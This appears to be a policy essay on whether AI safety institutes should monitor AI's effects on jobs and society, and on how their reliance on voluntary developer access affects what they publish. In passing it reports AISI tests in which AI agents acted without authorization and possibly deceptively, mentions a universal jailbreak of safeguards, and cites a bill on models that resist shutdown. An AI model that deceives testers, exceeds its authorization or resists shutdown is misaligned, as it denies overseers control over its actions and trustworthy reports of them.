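Tax authorities and statistical offices hold the pay data and have long counted workers. Britain and the United States have both asked bodies other than their AI safety institutes to study how AI affects employment, although AISI lists the labor market among its interests. Jobs are therefore a good test of what an institute could add when other bodies already do most of the measuring.

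### What the US plan assigned and what arrived

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains two tasks on tracking AI's effects on jobs, reproduced in *Just-released White House AI Action Plan has they two items involving BLS* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis are to study AI's impact on the labor market with data they already collect, such as the Census Bureau's regular survey of which firms use AI. They could then analyze job creation, displacement and wages. The Labor Department is to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to lead a lasting federal effort on the same subject, with recurring analyses and scenarios for different levels of AI impact.

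The hub is late. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* promised that the hub would launch in January. The following spring, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, a department official promised it in "the coming months", along with data that companies had never shared with the government before. In July 2026, the government's page, *AI workforce hub*, still described it in the future tense.

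By then, the department had opened a data portal with 42 datasets and published a framework for AI literacy. It had also signed an agreement with the National Science Foundation that includes research on how AI is reshaping labor markets, as Smith (2026) reported in *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative*. These may be useful, but none of them regularly measures AI's effect on jobs. The Census Bureau has done better, with two 2026 working papers on young workers that are among the best evidence available, though it's unclear whether the plan had anything to do with them.

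Two Senate bills would improve the data. The Workforce Transparency Act would have the Labor Department and the statistical agencies gather anonymized company data on how AI is changing work. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. Companies could decline to take part without penalty, so firms that had replaced staff with AI might stay out, and the database would then understate the effect on jobs. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would look for ways to give researchers secure access to individual records and to improve forecasts.

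### Britain's separate institute

In January 2026, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* acknowledged that the evidence was not clear enough to answer many of the questions that mattered most for policy. The same day, the technology secretary announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit. *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026) says the unit would monitor AI's effects on the economy and advise on when new policies were needed, with help from a panel of business and union experts.

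Less than five months later, the government merged the unit into a new AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and AISI's parent department. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says the institute follows AISI's model of a specialist body inside government that can hire outsiders and move quickly. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs the institute. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data with it on how they use AI at work, and it inherited the unit's access to LinkedIn data. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share insights about how people in Britain use AI.

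Ministers liked AISI's structure enough to copy it, but they gave the work on economics to a new institute. That institute doesn't own the most important records. The government says only that it will work with the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics "to explore what data could be made available". AISI would have had to ask for the same data, but the new institute has a better chance of getting it because the Treasury is one of its parent departments.

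### Why statistical agencies start ahead

Statistical agencies can use tax and payroll records that few others may see, and people have some reason to trust them with other information too. US law, for example, makes it a crime for Census Bureau staff to reveal an identifiable person's answers. An employer might tell such an agency that it had stopped hiring trainees, but hesitate to tell a body that works closely with AI companies.

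The agencies also have data going back decades. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey that produces the American unemployment rate, dates back to the 1940s, so it includes youth unemployment from before ChatGPT. AISI's survey of emotional support, by contrast, came too late to provide a baseline.

Their third advantage is size, which matters more than it might seem. Suppose a survey questions 1,000 young workers, chosen by simple random sampling, and finds that 6% are unemployed. That is close to the real American rate for recent graduates, which *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives as 5.6% for the second quarter of 2026. The 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points:

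1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015

However, a monitor would also want to know whether the rate had changed over time and whether it had changed more for workers whose jobs AI can do, and each of these comparisons adds error.

| What the survey estimates | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| This year's unemployment rate, from 1,000 people | 1.5 |
| Change since last year, with 1,000 people each year | 2.1 |
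| Gap between 500 workers in AI-exposed jobs and 500 in other jobs | 2.9 |
| Change in that gap since last year | 4.2 |

If AI pushed the rate up from 6% to 7%, a survey of 1,000 people a year would detect the change only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would require surveying about 9,500 young workers a year. An institute could pay for a survey that large, but it would duplicate something that already exists.

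Large surveys can detect small changes in broad groups. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) found that unemployment among college graduates in more AI-exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Such surveys have more trouble detecting changes in narrow groups, such as 23-year-old bookkeepers.

### The dispute over young workers

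Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) avoided the sampling problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided the ranking into fifths.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had kept pace with the other occupations. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

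Firms mostly hired fewer young workers, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. That fits the studies of Denmark and the United States cited by Bengio and colleagues, which found no discernible effect of AI on overall employment.

A month later, Fairlie and Wu (2026) reported in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that they had looked for the damage in the CPS and not found it. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was 7.3%, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which was higher than a year before but within the normal range for summer. It also hadn't risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted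 a job but weren't looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still hadn't risen significantly.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. About 57% of the young workers in the payroll sample started out in exposed occupations, so 570 of every 1,000 had exposed jobs and 430 had other jobs. An 11% fall in exposed jobs and a 10% rise in the others would leave 507 and 473 employed, or 980 in total. The 19% gap between the groups therefore amounts to 20 fewer employed workers per 1,000. Even if all 20 were unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by only about two percentage points, which a survey of 1,000 people a year could easily miss.

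Some of the 20 would have gone back to college instead. Others would count as employed even though they weren't in the job they trained for, such as a computing graduate who works in a shop. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), one of the two Census Bureau studies, found that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors.

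Dominski and Lee point out that the CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no last occupation, so a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations will tend to miss the people whom firms never hired.

The payroll figures have problems too. ADP's clients are larger than average, and job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a government survey much larger than the CPS. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, which could have been due to chance. Results from the two sources were close in professional, information and financial services and differed mainly in education, health and public administration, so the 19% probably shouldn't be applied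 to the whole country.

### Remote work as the rival explanation

Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer experienced workers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that this explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. The rise was small, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

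Timing also supports the remote-work explanation. David Deming, a Harvard economist, says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared (OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, 2026). But Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably respond that AI-exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and the early fall only brought them back to their 2018–2019 level. Those occupations then fell about 18 points further relative to the least exposed occupations, and were still falling in 2026.

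Statistical controls haven't settled whether AI has reduced junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, two economists who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to the payroll data, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 18 points to 15. Accounting for education reduced it more, to 9. Accounting for remote work, education and sensitivity to interest rates together left a gap of 8 points with a margin of error of about 11, which is compatible with no effect. However, AI is especially good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect.

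The other Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), used government records that link workers to employers. It found that employment of the youngest workers fell by 12% in the most AI-exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again because of reduced hiring. Tucker estimates that interest rates and other monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring fell immediately, which slightly weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few firms can have reorganized around ChatGPT in its first few months. Some may have held back on hiring, though, while they waited to see what it could do.

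Evidence from elsewhere is no clearer. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarizes a German study that found an effect on young workers too small to distinguish from chance. It also describes a study of 110 economies, in which job advertisements fell in AI-exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. The European Central Bank, as quoted in *The Capability Transfer*, thinks the evidence isn't yet enough to attribute the trouble to either AI or remote work.

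It seems likely that AI has cost some young Americans a first job in white-collar work. How many is still anybody's guess.

### What data would settle it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Such records would settle whether ADP's clients are typical. To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers would also need to know when each firm began using AI, for which tasks, and how often its staff came into the office. They can't learn this from the ADP data because its firms are anonymous.

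Even with complete records, AI's effect on jobs would be hard to isolate because firms, like the benefits offices in the earlier example, choose when to adopt it. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar firms that got AI at different times by chance, for example through a government program that gave out licenses by lottery.

| Data needed | Who has it | What a testing institute could do |
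|---|---|---|
| Every job, with age and pay | Tax authorities and statistical agencies | Nothing |
| Each worker's occupation | Employers, payroll companies and some surveys | Nothing |
| Time spent working from home | Employers and household surveys | Nothing |
| When and how each firm uses AI | Employers and AI developers | Help to obtain it and check its quality |
| When AI became able to do each task | Nobody, for most tasks | Measure it |

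### What a testing institute could add

The last row of the table could help a good deal with the dispute. The main exposure ratings in the payroll study come from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and don't change over time. An institute could instead determine when models became reliable at particular tasks. Suppose they became reliable at bookkeeping in 2024 and at insurance claims in 2026, and that people had been doing both jobs from home since 2020. If firms stopped hiring junior bookkeepers in 2024 but kept hiring junior claims handlers until 2026, remote work would be a poor explanation.

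With forecasts of the same kind, an agency would know which workers to survey in larger numbers while it still had time to collect a baseline. AISI gained some experience of studying ordinary work through its productivity pilot with the Future of Work Unit. The pilot targeted a representative sample of the UK workforce, according to the AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work*.

Hiring doesn't depend only on what AI can do, though. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They randomly told some managers that the work was standardized and others that it called for judgment and knowledge of the context. The second group's willingness to use AI was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale. The vacancy was imaginary, and managers may be wrong about what AI can do. But their answers suggest that hiring could change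 noticeably when managers come to believe that AI can handle work that calls for judgment. An institute could test whether that belief was correct.

An institute could also help with usage data, which provides the evidence that is hardest to explain by remote work. Anthropic publishes figures on which occupational tasks people bring to Claude, and on whether they hand over the whole task or use Claude to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline in employment among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people handed tasks over. Each standard deviation of such use was associated with a fall of about 10% in employment at ages 22 to 25, and the association weakened steadily with age.

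These figures come from one company's customers, and Claude itself did the sorting. AISI's staff could check a sample of the sorting and persuade several developers to use the same categories. In Britain, the AI Economics Institute has its own agreement with developers, so it would need AISI mainly to check the sorting. In the United States, CAISI deals regularly with the developers and might help the Labor Department's hub by introducing it to them. But CAISI's agreements are about national security, and even the "economic security" in H.R. 9363 probably wouldn't cover collecting job statistics.

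### What wages and jobs leave out

A labor agency could report that employment and pay were fine while workers were losing bargaining power. For example, an insurer might have 400 claims handlers who could have stopped claims within a day by striking a few years ago. If AI could now keep most claims moving, their union might accept a new shift pattern that it would once have fought. Nobody would have lost a job or taken a pay cut. Kulveit and colleagues would see this as part of gradual disempowerment, because the company needs its staff less. The TUC (2025), the federation of British unions, credits the labor movement with making past technologies serve the common good. If that's right, workers' loss of bargaining power could eventually affect everyone else too.

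The objection is a good one, but it mostly supports adding questions to the surveys that labor agencies already run. Agencies in both countries count strikes and union members. They could also ask workers whether their employer consulted them before bringing in AI, and how hard it would be to find a similar job. Weaker bargaining power should eventually affect pay as well. In the payroll data, the base pay of people who stayed with the same employer has grown more slowly in AI-exposed jobs, at all ages. That could be an early sign of weaker bargaining power, although the difference is small and the figures leave out bonuses.

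A testing institute is no better placed to study the insurer. It could estimate how many claims AI would process during a strike, which both sides would like to know, but it would have to ask the staff what they had given up, as any survey researcher would. The objection is harder to answer outside the workplace. A labor department has no reason to ask whether citizens can still change a minister's mind, and moving the job statistics to an AI safety institute wouldn't give it one.

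## Voluntary access and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings

A labor department can count workers without asking an AI company for anything. An AI safety institute needs developers to hand over their models, and critics of a wider remit can argue that this would make it timid about reporting what AI does to society. The argument has four premises:

1. Institutes test unreleased models only with the developers' consent.
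2. Findings about society threaten a developer's revenue more than findings about security do. A developer can patch a security flaw, but the remedy for a social harm may be for people to use AI less.
3. Developers can withdraw their consent.
4. An institute that fears losing access will soften unwelcome findings or keep them to itself.

If all four are true, an institute that monitored society would either do it badly or put its other work at risk.

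### What is public about the agreements

Institutes in Britain and the United States test models with developers' consent. AISI had early access to almost every leading model by August 2026, according to the Reuters journalist Sandle, but only under voluntary agreements. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, an earlier British plan for an AI law would have made the institute an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. Parliament never passed that law. Asked in July 2025 whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers, a junior minister replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

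The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as memoranda with no legal force, which gave the institute access to the companies' models before and after release and let it send the companies feedback. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two sides have since renegotiated them. The most important question here is whether a company can read a report before publication, ask for changes or stop it, and the public descriptions leave that open.

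More is public about Britain's dealings with Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises the AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access" to the company's models, an exchange of information on AI's economic effects, and joint research on societal resilience. The memorandum isn't legally binding either, as Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* notes. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research agreement that provides for shared data and joint publications. One planned topic, according to Google DeepMind (2025), is how a model can harm people's wellbeing even while following their instructions correctly.

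AISI planned to study something close to emotional dependence with a company that sells a chatbot. Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could stay objective about its new partner's models. William Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, didn't answer directly, but said the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI and that the researchers would publish their results for anyone to review.

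That promise is worth having, but joint publication can soften findings without any censorship or threats. A company researcher who thinks a sentence is too strong can argue in good faith for a weaker one, as co-authors often do. Joint papers may still be good science, but they shouldn't be the only public evidence about a company's own product.

### What an unwelcome finding would cost

Security testing often benefits the developer, who can advertise any improvement. AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. For the next generation of models they needed several hours, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. A developer would have less reason to welcome a finding by AISI that a chatbot's warmth made people dependent on it. The obvious remedy would be a colder chatbot, and people in AISI's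 own trial found the colder versions less engaging, at least at first.

However, a security finding can also be very expensive for a developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both down for all users, days after unveiling them. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the block to Amazon researchers finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 returned for everyone after some weeks, but Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organizations. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June the administration also asked OpenAI, again for security reasons, to limit its next model to a small group of approved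 partners.

Suppose a chatbot earns £1 billion a year. Taking it off sale for three weeks would cost the developer about £58 million once. A finding that persuaded 5% of customers to leave for good would cost £50 million every year, which would add up to a larger loss by the end of the second year. But customers might not leave. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that might have been weakening them.

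Other findings about society would be good for business. Evidence that AI can do a junior employee's work is awkward for developers to discuss with a parliamentary committee, but it also helps them sell AI to employers. That may be part of why several developers have backed an American bill on workforce data and promised information to Britain's AI Economics Institute. The premise about revenue is most plausible for emotional dependence and lost skills, where the harm may grow with the use that developers are paid for.

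### The access dispute of 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not been able to test it first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Comparable American organizations got access. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

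Members of Parliament were already having trouble getting a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*). His committee had asked in July to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the workforce, and he complained that AISI had only just replied and had offered a date when members would be away.

De Zoete also wrote to Liam Byrne about Mythos 5.1 that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as saying Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. He pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as adding that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

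On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official explained that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations, arguing that AISI should have a leading role in AI safety.

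The White House then changed its mind, which LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, citing The Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's on 11 October. But the request must have been made before it was first reported, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the gap for that model was probably at least 40 days.

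On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google wasn't one of the two companies in the reported request, so his example is weak evidence about the reversal. AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that OpenAI, at least, was sharing its models. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. Narayan said, in remarks reported by The Indian Express, that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is.

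The dispute shows that AISI depends on access it can lose at short notice, but it isn't an example of a developer punishing a tester for a finding. As far as anyone has reported, a government made the request, not a developer. AISI had embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic in August by publishing how their models misbehaved in its tests, but OpenAI still gave it early access to GPT-6 Astra only weeks later. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, not only from AISI, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

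Developers can withdraw access, but so can a government. The Commerce Department's order in June applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A developer that wanted to help AISI couldn't have done so under that order.

This matters for monitoring because AISI may have more to fear from the American government than from the AI companies. A study of how American chatbots influence British voters would touch on free speech, which American politicians take seriously. After the Mythos 5.1 story broke, one American lawyer suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it censored less. Nobody has produced evidence that online speech rules affected the timing of Britain's access, but an AISI director would have reason to consider the remark before publishing such a study.

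### Critical findings from AISI

AISI has repeatedly published results that were probably unwelcome to developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview in April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. That left little time to negotiate the wording. In August, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026), AISI disclosed that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted without authorization, and possibly deceptively, during its tests. Eastern Eye reports that AISI also acknowledged it shouldn't have given the models unrestricted internet access without closer supervision.

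In the best example, AISI published an investigation on 23 October into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in that incident. This was less than two weeks after access was reportedly restored. If the dispute had made AISI wary of publishing unwelcome findings, it would probably have waited a few months.

An AI company may not mind a government publishing some alarming results, though, because they also advertise what its models can do. In December, for example, AISI announced that a company's models had solved the hardest cyber test. Findings that a model deceived its testers are harder to use as advertising, so they are better evidence of an institute's independence.

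For social research, the best evidence on whether AISI can publish unwelcome findings and keep its access is the persuasion study in *Science*. It reported how often a named OpenAI model made inaccurate claims, and AISI continued to test OpenAI's models afterwards. But this wasn't a very severe test, because the study didn't require an unreleased model or conclude that people should use chatbots less.

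Another problem is that outsiders see only what AISI publishes. Even if it published many critical reports, they couldn't tell whether a director had quietly dropped a study of dependence on AI because the timing was bad. AISI could deal with this fairly easily by announcing each study of the public before it starts, with the main question and a date for the results, so that outsiders could at least notice if a report was missing.

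The American center has stopped publishing its assessments, reportedly on the administration's instructions. Congress began asking about this in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). So the premise that institutes will withhold results has proved true in one country, but apparently because of the government. OpenAI, a developer, had by August asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

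### Publication under H.R. 9363

The version of H.R. 9363 that the House Science Committee considered in June would let the center's director decide what to publish, so a director could legally publish nothing for five years.

The permission is also limited. It covers the clause on evaluating AI systems and security flaws, but not the separate clause on assessing trends in AI development, which is the closest thing in the bill to monitoring. The center could probably still publish its trend assessments, since another clause sets review rules for anything it publishes, but a cautious lawyer could cite the omission as a reason not to publish them.

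Another clause covers any information that a developer provides to the center for its work. The center couldn't publish this information without the developer's consent, and nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. If a developer provided records showing that thousands of teenagers talked to its chatbot through the night, a state that wanted to restrict the chatbot would need other evidence.

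It is less clear whether the consent rule would apply to the center's own results. If testers broke through a model's safeguards in ten minutes, they could probably publish that time because they measured it themselves. But if the developer supplied a million conversations and testers counted how many showed signs of dependence, the developer could argue that the percentage was merely a summary of its own information.

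There are legitimate reasons for confidentiality. Developers will share more information if they know that rivals and hackers won't see it, and publishing a description of a weakness can help attackers. Statistical agencies promise secrecy for similar reasons, but they hide each respondent's answers and publish the totals. The bill does not distinguish between individual answers and totals.

An amendment could let the center publish combined figures without anyone's consent, but in an industry this small, combined figures don't hide each company's data well. If only two developers supplied data, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A monitor might have to publish broad ranges or persuade the companies to accept being identifiable.

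### Monitoring that needs no developer

This matters less if a monitor can do its work without the companies, and much of what was needed in the earlier examples doesn't involve them.

| What a monitor would measure | Who could refuse | If developers withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| How many people turn to chatbots for emotional support | The people surveyed | Work continues |
| How many planted errors benefits staff catch | The department | Work continues |
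| Appeals, pay and hiring | Tribunals, tax authorities, statistical agencies | Work continues |
| How a downloadable model affects volunteers | The volunteers | Work continues |
| What people discuss with commercial chatbots, and for how long | Developers | Work mostly stops |
| What an unreleased model can do | Developers or their governments | Work stops |

Usage logs would be the most serious loss, because surveys miss whatever users don't notice. Some users would share their own chat histories, which would help, but the people most embarrassed by their conversations would be the least likely to do so.

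The table understates the strength of the dependence argument because one institute would do all the work it lists. A developer that disliked the institute's survey of lonely chatbot users couldn't stop the survey, but it could delay giving the institute its next model. A statistical agency that ran the same survey would have no such access to lose. This is the strongest case for the dependence argument, and it counts against putting surveys and model tests under one director more than against monitoring itself.

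A developer that carried out a threat to withdraw would lose free expert testing and a useful reference from a government. But private evaluators may soon offer much of that, which would make the threat more credible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements from November 2026 that give four outside organizations deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, with public reports to follow. All four will study the models and OpenAI's safeguards, but none of the planned work concerns how ChatGPT affects its users. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit such evaluators' access or dispense with their evaluations.

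Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should respond to its uncertain access to unreleased models by doing more work besides testing them, such as helping British firms that check AI systems become trusted providers. Surveys of the public would also fit that advice, because they would keep producing results during a dispute with Washington, when model testers might have little new to test.

### Compulsory access

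The direct way to end institutes' dependence on voluntary access is to require developers to cooperate. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 news by arguing that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in its *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. Narayan had said in August that the government would look at regulation if it seemed useful, which is a weak commitment.

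The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would go further. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release or after major changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could release it if the government missed its deadline.

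The bill would make testing mandatory for the models it covers, but it would contribute almost nothing to monitoring AI's effects on society. The reviews would check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would take place before the public had used the model, so there would be no usage data to examine. The most relevant information would be in the deployment plan, which might reveal that a company intended to market an AI companion to teenagers, but not how the companion affected them. An intelligence agency is also not well suited to publishing unwelcome findings. Gottheimer lists workforce effects among the subjects for the next Congress, separately from this bill.

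Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports instead of access. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangers such as a model that resists shutdown or the theft of a model's inner workings. Such a deadline suits events that happen on a particular date, but not gradual changes such as a country's clerks forgetting how to judge benefits claims.

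The draft Great American AI Act also relies on incident reports from large developers, as FedScoop describes, but it would get its data on AI use from federal surveys. Those surveys make it the most useful of the three for measuring AI's effects on society, and they require nothing from developers.

A law written for monitoring could instead require each large developer to report once a year, using fixed definitions, how many people in each age group used its chatbot, how long they spent on it, and what share of conversations were about personal problems. The law would also need to specify who must publish the totals and when, because compulsory access alone would leave ministers as free as before to withhold the results. Companies that now talk to AISI every day might respond to such a law by sending only what it required, through their lawyers.

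Britain would have a further difficulty with American companies' models. Parliament could order Anthropic to give AISI its next model, but if the US Commerce Department forbade the transfer, Anthropic would have to break one country's law or stop selling the model in Britain. A duty to report statistics about British users would probably be easier to enforce, because the company wouldn't have to send its model abroad.

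## Broad mandates and the survival of technology assessment bodies

An institute that is free to publish unwelcome findings about society might still lose its funding for doing so. One argument for a narrow remit is that a body that studies everything a technology does to society will sooner or later offend somebody powerful enough to close it, while a body that only runs technical tests makes fewer enemies and lasts. The best evidence on this argument comes from *technology assessment*, the publicly funded study of a technology's wider consequences, usually for a parliament. Governments have set up technology assessment bodies since the 1970s and have closed several.

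### The Office of Technology Assessment

The best-known technology assessment body to have closed is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for the US Congress from 1974 to 1995. Its mandate was very broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the 1972 act that created OTA called for "competent, unbiased information" on the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technology. Members of Congress wanted early warning of harms as well as benefits, and they wanted their own source of advice because they were tired of depending on the president's experts.

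A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw OTA, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. Most studies began with a request from a committee chair. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, OTA also required the agreement of the committee's senior minority-party member, so that neither party could easily use it against the other.

OTA started with a budget of $2 million a year. By 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A typical report took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000. The staff consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year, and over two decades they produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents, on subjects from wheelchairs to nuclear proliferation.

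Some of this work clearly mattered. In 1983, OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found no scientific support for using them to screen employees. Congress restricted their use by employers in 1988. In 1994, OTA examined a plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers for the Social Security Administration. The New Atlantis reports that Congress saved several hundred million dollars by working from OTA's options. Those savings would have covered OTA's budget for more than ten years, but Congress closed the office in 1995.

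### The reports that made enemies

OTA's first crisis was over patronage and partisan control, and had little to do with the subjects it studied. In its early years, board members could place their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 Republicans accused Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's Democratic chairman, of running the office for his own purposes. OTA's next director, Russell Peterson, ended the patronage. One senator privately threatened to halve the budget if he did, and Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organization.

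Peterson's broad agenda then got him into trouble. He consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of large, long-term subjects, including population growth and contraception. Orrin Hatch, a conservative senator on the board, was furious. By Peterson's account, Hatch accused him of ethical lapses and waste, and Peterson resigned in early 1979 partly to end the quarrel.

The longest-lasting resentment came from OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984, a physicist working under contract for OTA concluded that the chance of a shield that worked as advertised was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly. OTA published a fuller and more balanced report the next year. In a third report, published in 1988, OTA expected the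 system to stop at best a modest fraction of incoming Soviet missiles, and Democrats used that report to scale back the program. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

This history is a poor fit for the argument for a narrow remit. The 1984 paper examined whether lasers and similar weapons could shoot down missiles. That is a question about what a technology can do, so the paper was much closer to a model evaluation than to a study of society. Yet it made the Office of Technology Assessment more dangerous enemies than the reports on wheelchairs or Alzheimer's disease did. The row over contraception does fit the argument, but the office's last report thanked Hatch, along with other members, for trying to save it in 1995.

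### How Congress ended it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, ending four decades of Democratic control of the House. The new leaders had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the bill they brought to the House floor in June 1995 contained no money for OTA.

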